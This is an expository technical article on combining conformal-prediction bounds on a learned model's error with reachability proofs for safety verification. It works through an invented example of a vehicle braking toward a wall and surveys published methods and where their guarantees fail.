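# Combining statistical bounds on model error with reachability proofs

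## What is proved about the model and what is measured about the system

Reachability analysis checks that a system which changes over time, such as a car, a drone or a chemical plant, cannot enter a dangerous state. The analyst computes a set that contains every state the system can reach within some period, then checks that the set contains no dangerous state. This requires equations, and many modern systems have no usable ones because they contain neural networks, proprietary software or physical effects too complicated to write down. In those cases, engineers fit a model to recorded runs and analyse the model. The resulting proof is about the model, so to draw conclusions about the system they must also measure how far the system's behaviour differs from the model's.

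Several research groups now make that measurement with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a sample of past errors to bound the next one. For example, Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh (2024), in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift*, learn a model from simulated runs, compute the set of states it can reach, and enlarge that set by a conformal bound on the model's error.

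In an invented example, a vehicle moves along a straight line towards a wall at position 10 m. Its engineers care about the next 50 time steps of 0.1 seconds each. They have a learned model of the vehicle's motion and 100 recorded runs that they did not use to build it.

### The model and its reachable tube

A dynamics model takes the present state of a system (here, position and speed) and gives either the next state or the rate at which the state is changing. *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Chen, Rubanova and colleagues, 2018) introduced one widely studied kind, the neural ordinary differential equation, or neural ODE. A neural network g gives the rate of change, dz/dt = g(z), and a numerical solver uses it to compute a trajectory from a starting state. After training, g is a fixed formula, so one can prove theorems about it.

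The reachable set at a given time step contains every state the model can reach at that step from a given set of initial states. The reachable tube is the sequence of these sets, one for each time step. Simulation cannot produce the tube, because each simulation starts from a single position and even a small interval contains infinitely many positions.

Software can rarely compute the tube exactly either, so it computes a larger one. *Reachability Analysis of a General Class of Neural Ordinary Differential Equations* (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2022) defines a computed set as sound if it contains the model's output from every initial state in the starting set. A tube made of such sets is a sound overapproximation, which proves that every trajectory of the model from the starting set stays inside the tube. The tube may also include states that none of these trajectories reach. So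 if the tube stays clear of the wall, the model does too, but if the tube touches the wall, the analyst has learned little, because the model may never reach the states where they overlap.

Set propagation, the usual way to compute such a tube, applies the model's rule to a whole set of states, one step at a time. Suppose that in each step of the vehicle's learned model, the position grows by 0.1 times the speed, and the speed falls to 0.98 of its value. The vehicle starts in a box of states, with a position between 0 and 0.25 m and a speed between 2.3 and 2.5 m/s. After one step the position is at least 0 + 0.1 × 2.3 = 0.23 m and at most 0.25 + 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.50 m, while the speed lies between 2.254 and 2.45 m/s. These ranges form the next box, and the same arithmetic gives each later one. After fifty steps, the upper end of the position is 8.198 m. The model therefore provably stays below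 8.2 m for those five seconds, from every start in the original box.

A box does not record how position and speed are linked. The second box contains a vehicle at 0.50 m travelling at 2.254 m/s, which no start can produce, because only the fastest vehicle gets as far as 0.50 m and its speed is then 2.45 m/s. A zonotope can keep this link. It consists of a centre and a list of vectors, called generators, and contains every point obtained by adding to the centre each generator multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. The starting box is a zonotope with centre (0.125, 2.4) and generators (0.125, 0) and (0, 0.1). *Conformalized Data-Driven Reachability Analysis with PAC Guarantees* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a linear rule acts on a zonotope by acting on its centre and on each generator separately. One step of the vehicle's model gives centre (0.365, 2.352) and generators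 (0.125, 0) and (0.01, 0.098). The second generator now shifts position and speed together, so the zonotope excludes the impossible state.

Zonotopes are also easy to add. The Minkowski sum of two sets contains every sum of a point from one and a point from the other, and for zonotopes it is computed by adding the centres and pooling the generators. This helps with neural networks, whose rules are nonlinear. A tool can replace the rule with a linear approximation over the current set, then add a second set large enough to contain the approximation error. The tube stays sound but gets somewhat wider. *Training Mixed-Monotone Neural Networks for Verification Without Set Propagation* (2026) instead presents an architecture whose outputs can be enclosed using two ordinary evaluations of the network.

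Tools for this work exist but are still in development. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, handles neural ODEs and many other kinds of network, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). The computation can be slow. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues compared tools on a neural ODE of a cart balancing a pole. To analyze two seconds of motion, JuliaReach took 35.5 seconds and their own extension of NNV took 834.7 seconds. A third tool, Flow*, reached the two-hour time limit on every nonlinear neural ODE they tried. They note that they were not experts in all the tools and tested only a few settings of each.

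One tool in that comparison, GoTube, computes tubes that contain the model's trajectories only with a stated confidence. It grew out of the method in *On The Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* (2020). With such a tube, the result about the model is already probabilistic before anyone measures the real system. The vehicle's tube is deterministic, so the 8.2 m figure has no probability attached to it.

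### The gap between model and system

The proof is about the two-line rule above. If the real vehicle hits ice and slides to 11 m, the proof is still correct, because no trajectory of the model reaches 11 m. Hashemi and colleagues make the general point that the guarantees of reachability analysis with known dynamics are valid only for the dynamics the analyst put in.

In a case study, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues used a benchmark for adaptive cruise control, in which a neural network keeps a car at a safe distance from the car ahead. The benchmark includes equations for the car's motion. They trained two neural ODEs, one linear and one nonlinear, on simulation data to stand in for those equations, and computed a tube for each of the three models with the same controller. All three models came out safe, and the tubes were largely similar, with the original equations giving the smallest and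 the linear neural ODE the largest. This is encouraging about the learned models, but the proof that the original model is safe rests on its own tube, which took 14.9 seconds to compute. The linear neural ODE's tube took only 0.86 seconds but proved nothing about the original model, and someone who had only the neural ODE could not have known that the tubes would agree.

The model and the system sometimes differ in whether they meet a safety requirement. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression*, Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson (2026) search a learned neural ODE for inputs that make it violate a requirement, then test each candidate on the original system. Some candidates are spurious because the model violates the requirement but the system does not, and they use these cases to refine the model. The opposite error, where the model is safe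 but the system is not, is the dangerous one for a reachability proof, and searching the model cannot find it.

Proof alone can close the gap between model and system only when the system is a set of known equations. In *Neural Abstractions*, Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe (2023) train a network to approximate such equations and formally certify a bound on the approximation error. They then add a disturbance to the network's dynamics that can take any value up to that bound. If the disturbed model is safe, so is the original system. Engineers have no equations to check against for a physical vehicle or a closed-source simulator, so they can only run it and observe what it does.

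What they record is the residual, the distance between what the system does and what the model predicts. For one run of the vehicle, they start the model from the position and speed at which the real vehicle started, compare the two positions at each step, and keep the largest difference:

R = max |p(k) − p̂(k)| over k = 1, …, 50,

where p(k) is the measured position at step k and p̂(k) the predicted one. Each run thus yields a single number. (With several state variables in different units the errors need scaling first, as both Hashemi and colleagues and Huang and colleagues do.)

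If the engineers knew a number that R could never exceed, they could add it to 8.2 m and compare the sum with the wall's position. Recorded runs can only give them a number that R will seldom exceed, because the next run may always be worse than any so far.

### Split conformal prediction

The method for finding that number comes out of decades of work by Vladimir Vovk and collaborators, whose history *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recounts. The version that matters here, split conformal prediction, takes its name from splitting the data between fitting and calibration. Following Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, it runs like this:

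1. Fit the model on one set of runs and then leave it alone.
2. Take n further runs of the system, the calibration runs, and compute the residual of each.
3. Sort the n residuals from smallest to largest.
4. Choose the miscoverage α, the probability of failure one is willing to permit. The threshold q is the residual in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ of the sorted list, where the brackets mean rounding up.

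The residual of a new run then exceeds q with probability at most α. For the vehicle, n = 100, and the engineers choose α = 0.05. The position is 101 × 0.95 = 95.95, which rounds up to 96, so q is the 96th smallest of the 100 calibration residuals, or the fifth largest.

The guarantee needs one assumption, exchangeability. A sequence of random quantities is exchangeable if every reordering of it has the same joint distribution. Most papers make the stronger assumption that the runs are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), meaning that each comes from the same distribution and none affects another. A sequence can be exchangeable without being i.i.d. For example, if the engineers draw 101 runs at random without replacement from an archive of 5,000, the draws depend on one another slightly because each removes a run from the archive, but every order is equally likely.

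Suppose the new run's residual and the 100 calibration residuals are sorted from smallest to largest, with no two equal. Under exchangeability, the new residual is equally likely to occupy any of the 101 places. Since q is the 96th smallest calibration residual, the new one exceeds it exactly when it falls in places 97 through 101, which has probability 5/101, or about 4.95%. In general, if q is the k-th smallest of n calibration residuals, the new one exceeds it with probability (n+1−k)/(n+1), and setting k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉ makes this at most α. Ties can only lower the probability.

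The formula uses n+1 because the new run is ranked along with the n calibration runs. If an engineer chose the 95th smallest residual because 95 of the 100 calibration runs stayed within it, the failure probability would be 6/101, or about 5.9%, which is above the 5% target.

The counting argument does not depend on the model's accuracy or the shape of the error distribution. A poor model still gets a valid threshold, but it may be too large to show that the vehicle stops short of anything. The number of runs, n, also limits how small α can be. *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction* (Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) shows that a finite threshold requires n to be at least (1−α)/α, which means 19 runs for α = 0.05, 99 for α = 0.01 and 999 for α = 0.001. With 100 runs, the engineers could just reach 1% by using the largest residual they had seen. For 0.1%, the rank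 given by the formula exceeds the number of residuals, so the only valid threshold is infinity.

Hashemi and colleagues treat a whole run as one random draw, so they need exchangeability only between runs. The 50 positions within a run don't have to be exchangeable, and they aren't, because each depends on the one before. Exchangeability between runs can still fail. If the brakes wear a little with each run, the newest run will tend to have the largest residual, and the chance that this residual is among the five largest is no longer 5 in 101. Exchangeability can also fail if the system is calibrated on a dry track and used in the rain, or calibrated in a simulator and used on the road.

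Step 1 keeps the calibration runs separate from the training runs because fitting a model makes its errors on the training runs small. Residuals from those runs would be unrepresentatively low, so q would come out too small. Angelopoulos and colleagues explain that with separate calibration runs, one can treat the fitted model as fixed, so it applies in the same way to the calibration runs and the new run.

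Two other methods give similar bounds. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (Dietrich, Krasowski and Arcak, 2026) compares them with conformal prediction. Scenario optimisation looks for the smallest set that contains the sampled outcomes, except for a few it may discard, and bounds the probability that a new outcome falls outside that set. The holdout method takes a set that is already fixed, counts how many new test runs leave it, and uses the count to calculate an upper bound on the true violation rate.

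The engineers now have a proof that covers every start in the box but applies only to the model. They also have a threshold that applies to the vehicle, which a new run may exceed with probability up to 5%. That probability accounts for the randomness of both the calibration draw and the new run. What can they claim about the vehicle and the wall by combining the two results?

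## How a probable bound and a proof combine

Suppose the fifth-largest of the vehicle's 100 calibration residuals is 1.3 m, so the threshold q is 1.3 m. Adding q to the model's 8.2 m gives 9.5 m, which we compare with the wall at 10 m. A theorem with a short proof justifies this step.

### The argument step by step

Let M(k) be the interval of positions in the model's tube at step k. At step 50 it runs from 7.31 m to 8.20 m.

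1. Let E be the event that the new run's residual is at most q. The residual is the largest error of the run, so E means that |p(k) − p̂(k)| ≤ q at all 50 steps. Split conformal prediction gives E a probability of at least 1 − α.
2. The new run starts in the box, so the model's prediction p̂(k) lies in M(k) at every step. This comes from the reachability proof and has no probability attached.
3. The true position is the prediction plus an error, p(k) = p̂(k) + e(k). If E occurs, e(k) lies between −q and q. The position is then the sum of a point in M(k) and a point in [−q, q], so it lies in the Minkowski sum of the two sets, M(k) ⊕ [−q, q].
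4. The inflated tube consists of these sums, one for each step. The whole run stays inside it whenever E occurs, so the probability of staying inside is at least the probability of E, which is at least 1 − α.

*Scalable Data-Driven Reachability Analysis and Control via Koopman Operators* (Nath, Yin and Chou, 2026) proves its theorem this way, for simulated robots with up to 28 state variables. The model uses one neural network to translate the robot's state into coordinates in which its motion is nearly linear, and a second to translate back.

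Only step 1 involves chance. The reachability proof shows that if the run starts in the box, the prediction lies in the tube. This implication has no exceptions, so applying it inside E adds no failure probability. It doesn't remove any either, because E may fail in up to 5% of runs, and in those runs the proof still bounds the prediction but the vehicle may be far from it. Computing a tighter tube would give a smaller set with the same 5%. To reduce the 5%, the engineers have to choose a smaller α.

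### Two published versions

Hashemi and colleagues (2024) model the system with a neural network, which they call the surrogate model, that takes an initial state and returns the whole predicted trajectory at once. They avoid predicting one step at a time because each step's error would feed into the next prediction. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables and 100 time steps, the network returns 1,200 numbers. A verification tool then computes the model's tube, which they call the surrogate flowpipe and treat as one set in a space with a dimension for every state variable at every time step.

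The errors in those 1,200 numbers have different units, so each component j gets a positive weight w_j. The residual of a run is its largest weighted error,

R = max over j of w_j |e_j|,

where e_j is the error in component j. If R ≤ q, every component's error is at most q/w_j. The possible errors then fill a box centred on zero, with half-width q/w_j in direction j and half-width zero for the initial state, which the model takes as given. Hashemi and colleagues call this box the inflating zonotope. Their Theorem 4.1 states that the Minkowski sum of the surrogate flowpipe and the inflating zonotope contains a new run with probability at least 1 − α. (The theorem also allows for a limited difference between the simulator and the real system, at the price of a higher threshold.)

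Their proof uses a smaller set, a box around the prediction from the run's own starting state. The run stays in this box with probability at least 1 − α. Since the prediction lies in the flowpipe, the box lies inside the inflated flowpipe wherever the run starts. The theorem therefore replaces the box, which depends on the starting state, with a larger set that works for every starting state.

In one experiment, on a system with two state variables and a 95% target, training took 41 minutes, computing the tube took 22.5 seconds, and the conformal step took 0.09 seconds for 10,000 calibration runs. The conformal step is so fast that most of the work in the statistical half of the method is collecting the runs.

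An earlier paper by the same group, *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Dynamical Systems with Conformal Inference* (Hashemi, Qin and colleagues, 2023), used this method, bounding each component's error separately and then adding up the failure probabilities. The later *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) states the theorem more generally, for any set that contains the prediction errors with the required probability. The set need not be a box aligned with the state variables, and the paper uses principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to get a tighter set.

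Huang and colleagues make the same split with a simpler model. They fit a linear rule to recorded runs by least squares, with a matrix A for the state and a matrix B for the control input, and write each state as x(k) = x̂(k) + e(k), prediction plus error. What they call nominal sets enclose the predictions. The first nominal set N(0) is the set of initial states, and each later one follows from

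N(k+1) = A N(k) ⊕ B U(k),

where U(k) is the set of inputs the controller may apply at step k. The error set at step k is a box whose half-widths are q times the typical size of each component's error at that step, which they estimate from the training runs. Adding the two gives the reachable set,

R(k) = N(k) ⊕ (error box at step k).

e(k) includes all the random noise, so Huang and colleagues don't need to know how large the noise can get. The nominal sets allow for every starting state and every permitted input, so with any controller that respects the input limits, the run stays inside if the residual is at most q. A different controller may still change how often the residual is at most q.

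### What the engineers have established

At step 50, the vehicle's inflated tube is [7.31, 8.20] ⊕ [−1.3, 1.3] = [6.01, 9.50]. The upper end is lower at earlier steps, so the tube never exceeds 9.5 m and stays at least half a metre from the wall.

Suppose the engineers draw 100 calibration runs and one new run, all exchangeable, and the new run starts between 0 and 0.25 m at a speed between 2.3 and 2.5 m/s. They set q to the fifth-largest calibration residual and enlarge the model's tube by q. Then, with probability at least 95%, the new run stays inside the enlarged tube at all 50 time steps. For the 100 calibration runs they actually drew, the enlarged tube ends at 9.5 m.

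The 95% applies to this whole procedure, and 9.5 m is one outcome of it. The engineers have shown only that a collision within the first five seconds is unlikely. The fastest vehicle in the model is still moving at 0.91 m/s at five seconds, and if nothing else slows it down, it passes 10 m in the model at step 75. To cover later times, the engineers would need a longer tube and residuals from longer runs.

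The inflated tube is also not an overapproximation of what the vehicle can do. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (2026) points out that, for conformal methods in general, a set that contains a new run with a prescribed probability need not be close to the full set of reachable states. The vehicle could still slide on ice to 11 m without contradicting anything the engineers have established, as long as such runs are rare enough.

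### Why runs stay inside more often than the theorem requires

If E holds, the run stays inside the tube, but a run can also stay inside when E fails. For example, from the slowest start in the box, at 0 m and 2.3 m/s, the model predicts a position of 7.31 m at step 50. If the vehicle reaches 8.9 m, the error is about 1.6 m and E has failed. But 8.9 m is still inside the inflated tube, because the tube also covers the fastest start. The vehicle would have to overshoot the prediction by about 2.2 m to leave through the upper end at that step.

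E also fails when the error is harmless, as when a vehicle falls 1.5 m behind its prediction and so stays further from the wall. The engineers could avoid this by using the largest overshoot, max (p(k) − p̂(k)), as the residual. The resulting threshold could not exceed 1.3 m, since a run's overshoot never exceeds its two-sided error. They would have to choose this definition before looking at the calibration runs.

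Two of the papers measured both frequencies by testing each inflated tube on new simulated runs. The last two rows of the table come from a stress test in which Hashemi and colleagues made the noise stronger than it was during calibration and did not correct the threshold.

| System | Target | Residual within q | Run inside inflated tube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, 5 variables (Huang and colleagues) | 95% | 98.0% | 100.00% |
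| Periodic system, 2 variables (Hashemi and colleagues) | 95% | 95.05% | 96.31% |
| Quadcopter, stronger noise (Hashemi and colleagues) | 70% | 49.64% | 100% |
| Van der Pol oscillator in reversed time, stronger noise (Hashemi and colleagues) | 77% | 55.73% | 56.52% |

Huang and colleagues call the two frequencies score coverage and set coverage. They wanted a stronger kind of guarantee, so they used the second-largest of 100 calibration scores as the threshold instead of the fifth-largest, which the ordinary rule would take. This choice raised score coverage above the 95% target. By the ranking argument, a new run's score stays within the second-largest with probability 99/101, or 98.0%, which matches the score coverage they observed. Set coverage reached 100% because the runs whose scores exceeded the threshold still stayed inside the set.

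The quadcopter result is more worrying. The residual bound held in fewer than half of the runs when it should have held in 70%, yet all 10,000 test runs stayed inside the tube. Someone who checked only whether runs stayed inside would have concluded that the calibration was sound. The oscillator's tube had almost no slack, so the same fault led about 43% of its runs to leave the tube. One likely reason for the difference is that Hashemi and colleagues computed the oscillator's model tube exactly but used a faster, looser method for the quadcopter.

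High containment on test runs is therefore weak evidence about the residual bound. Nath and colleagues used 100 calibration runs per robot. They report that 100% of test runs stayed inside the tube for four robots with a 99% target, and 99.5% for a fifth with a 95% target. They present the constant 100% containment with small calibration sets as an advantage in data efficiency. This may be a practical advantage on those robots, but it depends on how much room the tube leaves, and the theorem still guarantees only 99%.

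Huang and colleagues also used the slack to get a smaller set by calibrating containment directly. Each run's score is then the smallest q for which the run stays inside the inflated sets. This score is never larger than the usual one, so the threshold cannot be larger either. In their linear example, the volume of the final set fell to about a sixth, with 98.2% of runs inside.

The vehicle's engineers could also drop the model. They could note the farthest position in each of the 100 runs, take the fifth-largest, and have a 95% bound on the next run's position without any reachability analysis. This takes less work and may well give a lower number than 9.5 m, but the bound then depends on where in the box the runs tended to start. If few calibration runs began near the fast corner and later runs often do, the bound will be too low. With the model, the tube may be looser, but the proof accounts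 for the position in the box, and the data are needed only for the error. Huang and colleagues found that directly calibrated sets, with or without a model, lost coverage in most of their tests with changed initial states or controllers, while the sets they built from prediction errors did not.

### What breaks the theorem

Step 2 fails if the tube is unsound, which an ordinary programming error can cause. *Proof Checking Continuous Reachability* (Qian and Platzer, 2026) reports soundness bugs in two implementations of reachability with Taylor models, a technique that Flow* and JuliaReach both use. A Taylor model encloses the solution of a differential equation in a polynomial plus an interval for the remaining error. Calibration does not protect against such bugs, because a residual compares the system with a single prediction and never involves the tube. If a bug put the top of the vehicle's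 tube at 8.2 m when the model can reach 9.2 m, the engineers would still measure q = 1.3 m and announce 9.5 m.

To solve this, they let any tool, trusted or not, compute the enclosure, and then have a separate program check a proof that the enclosure is correct. They implemented such a checker in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant, and used it to certify safety properties from a recent competition for reachability tools. The checker handles only differential equations built from polynomials, which excludes many neural ODEs.

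Step 2 also fails if the run starts outside the box. Hashemi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the initial state falls outside the proved set with probability zero. Suppose a vehicle sets off from 0.25 m at 2.9 m/s, a little faster than the box allows. The model predicts 9.47 m at step 50. If the vehicle overshoots that by 1 m, its residual is well within q, so E has occurred, but 10.47 m is past the wall and the vehicle has hit it. The tube was computed correctly but did not apply to that start. If the engineers know that at most 2% of runs start outside the box, they can subtract the 2% from 95% and claim 93%.

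Sensor error can cause the same problem, because the model starts from a measured state, which may fall outside the box even when the true state is inside. Huang and colleagues therefore enlarge the initial set by a bound on the sensor error before they propagate it. They enlarge the final sets by the same amount, because the calibrated error then refers to measured positions, while the safety claim is about true ones.

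The third way to lose the theorem's guarantee is to measure the residual against one model and verify another. Step 3 requires the residual and the tube to use the same p̂(k). An engineer might calibrate a network, retrain it to fix a weakness, and compute the tube for the new version. Or the network might be too large for the verification tool, so the engineer verifies a simplified copy but still computes the residuals from the original. In either case, the threshold bounds the distance to a prediction that may lie outside the tube.

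Hashemi and colleagues faced a version of this problem with the quadcopter. They trained the network to predict only every second time step and interpolated the rest. They built the interpolation into the network's last layer so that the verification tool analysed the full 100-step prediction. Nath and colleagues similarly computed both the tube and the residuals after translating the prediction back into the robot's original coordinates, so the residuals include any translation error and the inflation allows for it.

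Verifiers usually analyse a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer runs it with rounding, so the model that is verified can differ from the one that runs. The computed result can also depend on the number format and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) deliberately built malicious classifier networks that detect such features of their environment and change their behaviour in response. Every verifier they tested failed to bound the outputs correctly. For the vehicle's two-line rule, however, rounding is negligible next to 1.3 m.

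If the difference between the prediction used for the residuals and the verified prediction might matter, the engineers can widen the tube to allow for it. When the two predictions never differ by more than d, the true position on E is within q + d of the verified prediction, so the engineers should inflate the tube by q + d. If they can prove the bound d, the probability doesn't change. If they only estimate d from a sample of starts, they must add the estimate's failure probability to α.

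## Where the residual bound enters the reachability computation

The vehicle's engineers computed the model's tube and then added 1.3 m to it. Other methods use an error bound earlier. Some bound the error of a single step and add that bound at every step while computing the tube. Others use samples to estimate a constant, such as how fast the model's error can change from one state to another, and pass it to a worst-case calculation that treats it as known. These choices can lead to tubes of very different sizes, and the safety claim depends on a different event in each case.

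### Enlarging the finished tube

For the 9.5 m claim, the event is that the new run stays within 1.3 m of its prediction at all 50 steps. The model gets no information after the start, so the distance between prediction and vehicle at step 50 reflects the errors accumulated over the whole run, including those that partly cancelled.

*JEPA-Shield* (2026) takes this approach for a robot planner whose predictions pass through several stages, and calibrates all the stages together with one score per run. The paper states that the bound holds for one new run that is exchangeable with the calibration runs, not for all the candidate plans at once. A planner that examines hundreds of candidates and keeps the one that looks safest may therefore pick one whose prediction is too optimistic.

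Long horizons are harder because the model has to predict far ahead. In *PCA-DDReach*, Hashemi and colleagues split the horizon into segments and train a separate small network for each. Each network still predicts directly from the initial state. For a powertrain with 27 state variables and 4,000 time steps, they trained 400 networks. Each of the 10,000 calibration runs still gave one score.

### Adding the error at every step

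Suppose the vehicle's position follows from its speed exactly as in the model, so that only the speed can go wrong. The engineers now restart the model at every step. They take the measured speed v(k), predict 0.98 v(k) for the next step, and record the one-step error

r(k) = v(k+1) − 0.98 v(k).

If the size of r(k) never exceeds w, widening the range of speeds by w at each step of the set propagation keeps the real state in the tube. The proof is by induction. If the real state lies in the tube at step k, the model's rule takes it to a point in the model's next set. The real next state differs from that point by at most w in speed, so it lies in the widened set.

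Early errors shift the final position the most because they affect it for the longest time. An error of 0.1 m/s in the first step shifts the final position by 0.31 m, while the same error in the last step doesn't shift it. If all 50 errors take their worst value, the upper end of the position rises by about 91 metres for every metre per second of w. With w = 0.014 m/s, this comes to 1.3 m, and the tube again ends at about 9.5 m.

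Engineers can bound other quantities in the same way, such as the error in a differential equation's rate of change (its vector field) or the error in a controller's action. In each case, the event is that the error stays within the bound at every step of the new run, at the states that run visits.

### A bound for one transition is not a bound for a run

The engineers could easily calibrate w wrongly. Suppose they pick one random step from each of the 100 runs and set w to the fifth-largest of the 100 one-step errors. Conformal prediction then guarantees that the error on one further random transition exceeds w with probability at most 5%. But the new run has 50 transitions. If each error exceeds w with probability 5%, independently of the others, the chance that none does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 7.7%. The induction fails at the first error that exceeds w. The run may still stay inside the tube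 because the tube has some slack, but the proof no longer guarantees that it will.

The transitions may also come from the wrong states. A random step can come from anywhere in a run, while the first step of every run happens at about 2.4 m/s. If the model errs most at high speed, errors in the early steps will exceed w more than 5% of the time, and errors in those steps shift the final position most. More generally, the distribution of states usually changes as a system evolves, so a one-step guarantee does not automatically extend to later steps, as Bakhtiaridoust, Baumann and Deka (2026) describe in *Uncertainty Quantification via Invariant-Measure Conformal Prediction*.

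Scoring each calibration run by its largest one-step error solves both problems. The engineers compute the maximum of |r(k)| over the 50 steps of each run and take the fifth-largest of the 100 maxima as w. If the runs are exchangeable, a new run has at least a 95% probability of keeping all its one-step errors within w, because the calibration runs had the same number of steps and passed through the same kinds of states. *Control Barrier--Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) applies this scoring to the error of a state estimator. The errors within a run may depend on each other and on the run's history, but all the runs must come from the same controller acting on the same system.

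Some planners have only an archive of single transitions. Nath, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) control robots from camera images in *Pixels to Proofs*. They divide the permitted failure probability of a plan by its number of steps, calibrate a one-step error set at that stricter level, and add the set at every step. This accounts for the number of steps but not for which states the robot visits, so their theorem also assumes that the error score at each step of the real run is exchangeable with the calibration scores. To make this plausible, they collect transitions from runs with varied starts and goals and keep the tube within a region that holds most of the calibration data. Neither measure proves the assumption. In a simulated task with a height limit, the method respected the limit in 94% of trials, against 31% or fewer for versions of the planner without error tubes.

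Other repairs deal with the states directly:

- Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues draw the calibration states from an invariant distribution, which is one that the system's own motion leaves unchanged. If the run starts from this distribution too, its state has the same distribution at every step, so the one-step threshold q remains valid at each of them. All of the first k steps stay within q with probability at least 1 − kα.
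- Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, give more weight to calibration transitions close to the planned state. They do not assume exchangeability. Instead, they add terms to the failure probability of each step for the difference between the error distributions, and for the real state's freedom to move within the tube. These terms depend on errors at states where there may be no data, so a user cannot simply read off the final probability.
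- *Chance-Constrained Neural MPC under Uncontrollable Agents via Sequential Convex Programming* (2025) divides the state space into regions and raises the error bound in each one, using an assumed limit on how fast the error distribution changes within a region.

The method of Bakhtiaridoust and colleagues also requires a limit on how much the model amplifies errors. If one step of the model can stretch the distance between two states by a factor of at most L, then after k steps the run is at most

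q (1 + L + L² + … + Lᵏ⁻¹)

away from its prediction. For L = 0.9 this never exceeds 10q, but for L = 1.05 it reaches 209q at step 50. The method suits systems in steady operation. It does not suit the braking vehicle, because the only speed that the model's rule leaves unchanged is zero.

### Estimating a constant for a worst-case computation

The factor L is a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function can change. The function's values at two points a distance d apart differ by at most Ld.

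Knuth, Chou and colleagues (2020), in *Planning with Learned Dynamics*, apply this idea to the model's error, which in a deterministic system is a fixed function of the state and the control input. Suppose every point of a region lies within distance b of some training point, and the largest error at any training point is e. Then the error anywhere in the region is at most

ε = Lb + e.

In their one-dimensional illustration, L is 0.192, b is 0.363 and e is 0.116, which gives ε = 0.186. The planner then treats ε as a hard limit on the error of each step.

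L is hard to estimate because the steepest slope may lie between the samples. Knuth and colleagues draw random pairs of points, compute the slope of the error between each pair, and keep the largest. They repeat this to get a sample of largest slopes, fit a reverse Weibull distribution to it, and check the fit with a statistical test. This distribution has a finite upper end, and their estimate of L is the upper limit of a confidence interval for that end. The estimate exceeds the true constant with a chosen probability ρ, though they note that this holds only as the number of pairs goes to infinity. The method needs three such constants. With ρ = 0.975 for each and independent samples, the probability that all three are overestimated is 0.975³, or about 92.7%.

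Later work still uses this estimator. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) uses the same method, and *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) uses a version of it to certify the stability of interconnected systems. *Online Data-Driven Reachability Analysis using Zonotopic Recursive Least Squares* (2025) uses a Lipschitz constant estimated from data in a zonotope computation and assumes that the data are evenly spread.

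Avoiding the infinite limit requires other prior knowledge. *Data-driven Reachability Verification with Probabilistic Guarantees under Koopman Spectral Uncertainty* (2025) estimates the maximum of a function from N random points. The estimate is too low by more than a chosen tolerance only if all N points miss the region where the function is within that tolerance of its maximum. If a random point lands in that region with probability at least 5%, the probability that 59 points all miss it is below 5%. But showing that the region is that large requires an upper bound on the function's Lipschitz constant.

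The 92.7% refers only to the sampling that produced the three estimates. If all three are high enough, the guarantee covers every run, but if any is too low, it may not cover any of them. Knuth and colleagues call the guarantee fairly strong because it holds for all time, unlike guarantees for a single trajectory.

Suppose the vehicle's one-step speed error depends only on its speed. The engineers measure the error at speeds 0.1 m/s apart, so every speed is within 0.05 m/s of a measured one. The largest error they find is 0.010 m/s, and they estimate the Lipschitz constant L at 0.08. This gives ε = 0.010 + 0.08 × 0.05 = 0.014 m/s, and the tube again ends at about 9.5 m. But suppose the brakes slip at speeds around 1.65 m/s, midway between two measured speeds, and the error there is far larger. Every run slows down through 1.65 m/s, so the error can exceed ε in every run. By contrast, a whole-run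 bound with α = 5% would allow the error to exceed the bound in one run in twenty on average.

The approach also fails for noisy systems. Knuth and colleagues point out that if two samples have the same state and input but different outcomes, the slope between them is infinite. Even without noise, some rules have no finite Lipschitz constant. Huang and colleagues tested their whole-run calibration, which needs no Lipschitz constant, on a system whose rule contains a square root. The square root is infinitely steep at zero, and every run crossed zero within five steps. The method's sets contained 99.96% of the test runs.

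### An image-based controller verified in two ways

In *Bridging Dimensions*, Geng, Baldauf and colleagues (2023) compared whole-run and per-step bounds on the same systems. The controllers acted on camera images, and verification tools cannot handle inputs with thousands of pixels, so the team trained small networks to imitate the controllers and verified those instead. The equations of motion were known, so the model differed from the system only in its controller.

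For two of the three systems, the image-based controller was a convolutional network that received a 64 × 64 image and a velocity. The small controllers had two layers of 20 neurons and received the exact state. They were trained to match the image-based controller's actions and to keep their Lipschitz constant low, which makes the computed tube tighter. The tool POLAR then computed a tube for the system with the small controller.

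Trajectory-based inflation runs both controllers from the same starting state and records the largest distance between the two trajectories at any one step. It then enlarges the finished reachable tube by the conformal threshold for this distance. Action-based inflation records the largest difference between the two controllers' actions during a run, and widens the small controller's output range by the conformal threshold for that difference at every step of the reachability computation. Both scores are maxima over a whole run, so each threshold applies to all the steps of a run together rather than to a single transition.

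The formal definition of the action-based score compares actions at matching times in two separate runs, while the published algorithm gives both controllers the states of the real run. The algorithm's version fits POLAR because POLAR tracks how the action depends on the state. The proof therefore requires a bound on how much the two controllers' actions differ in the same state.

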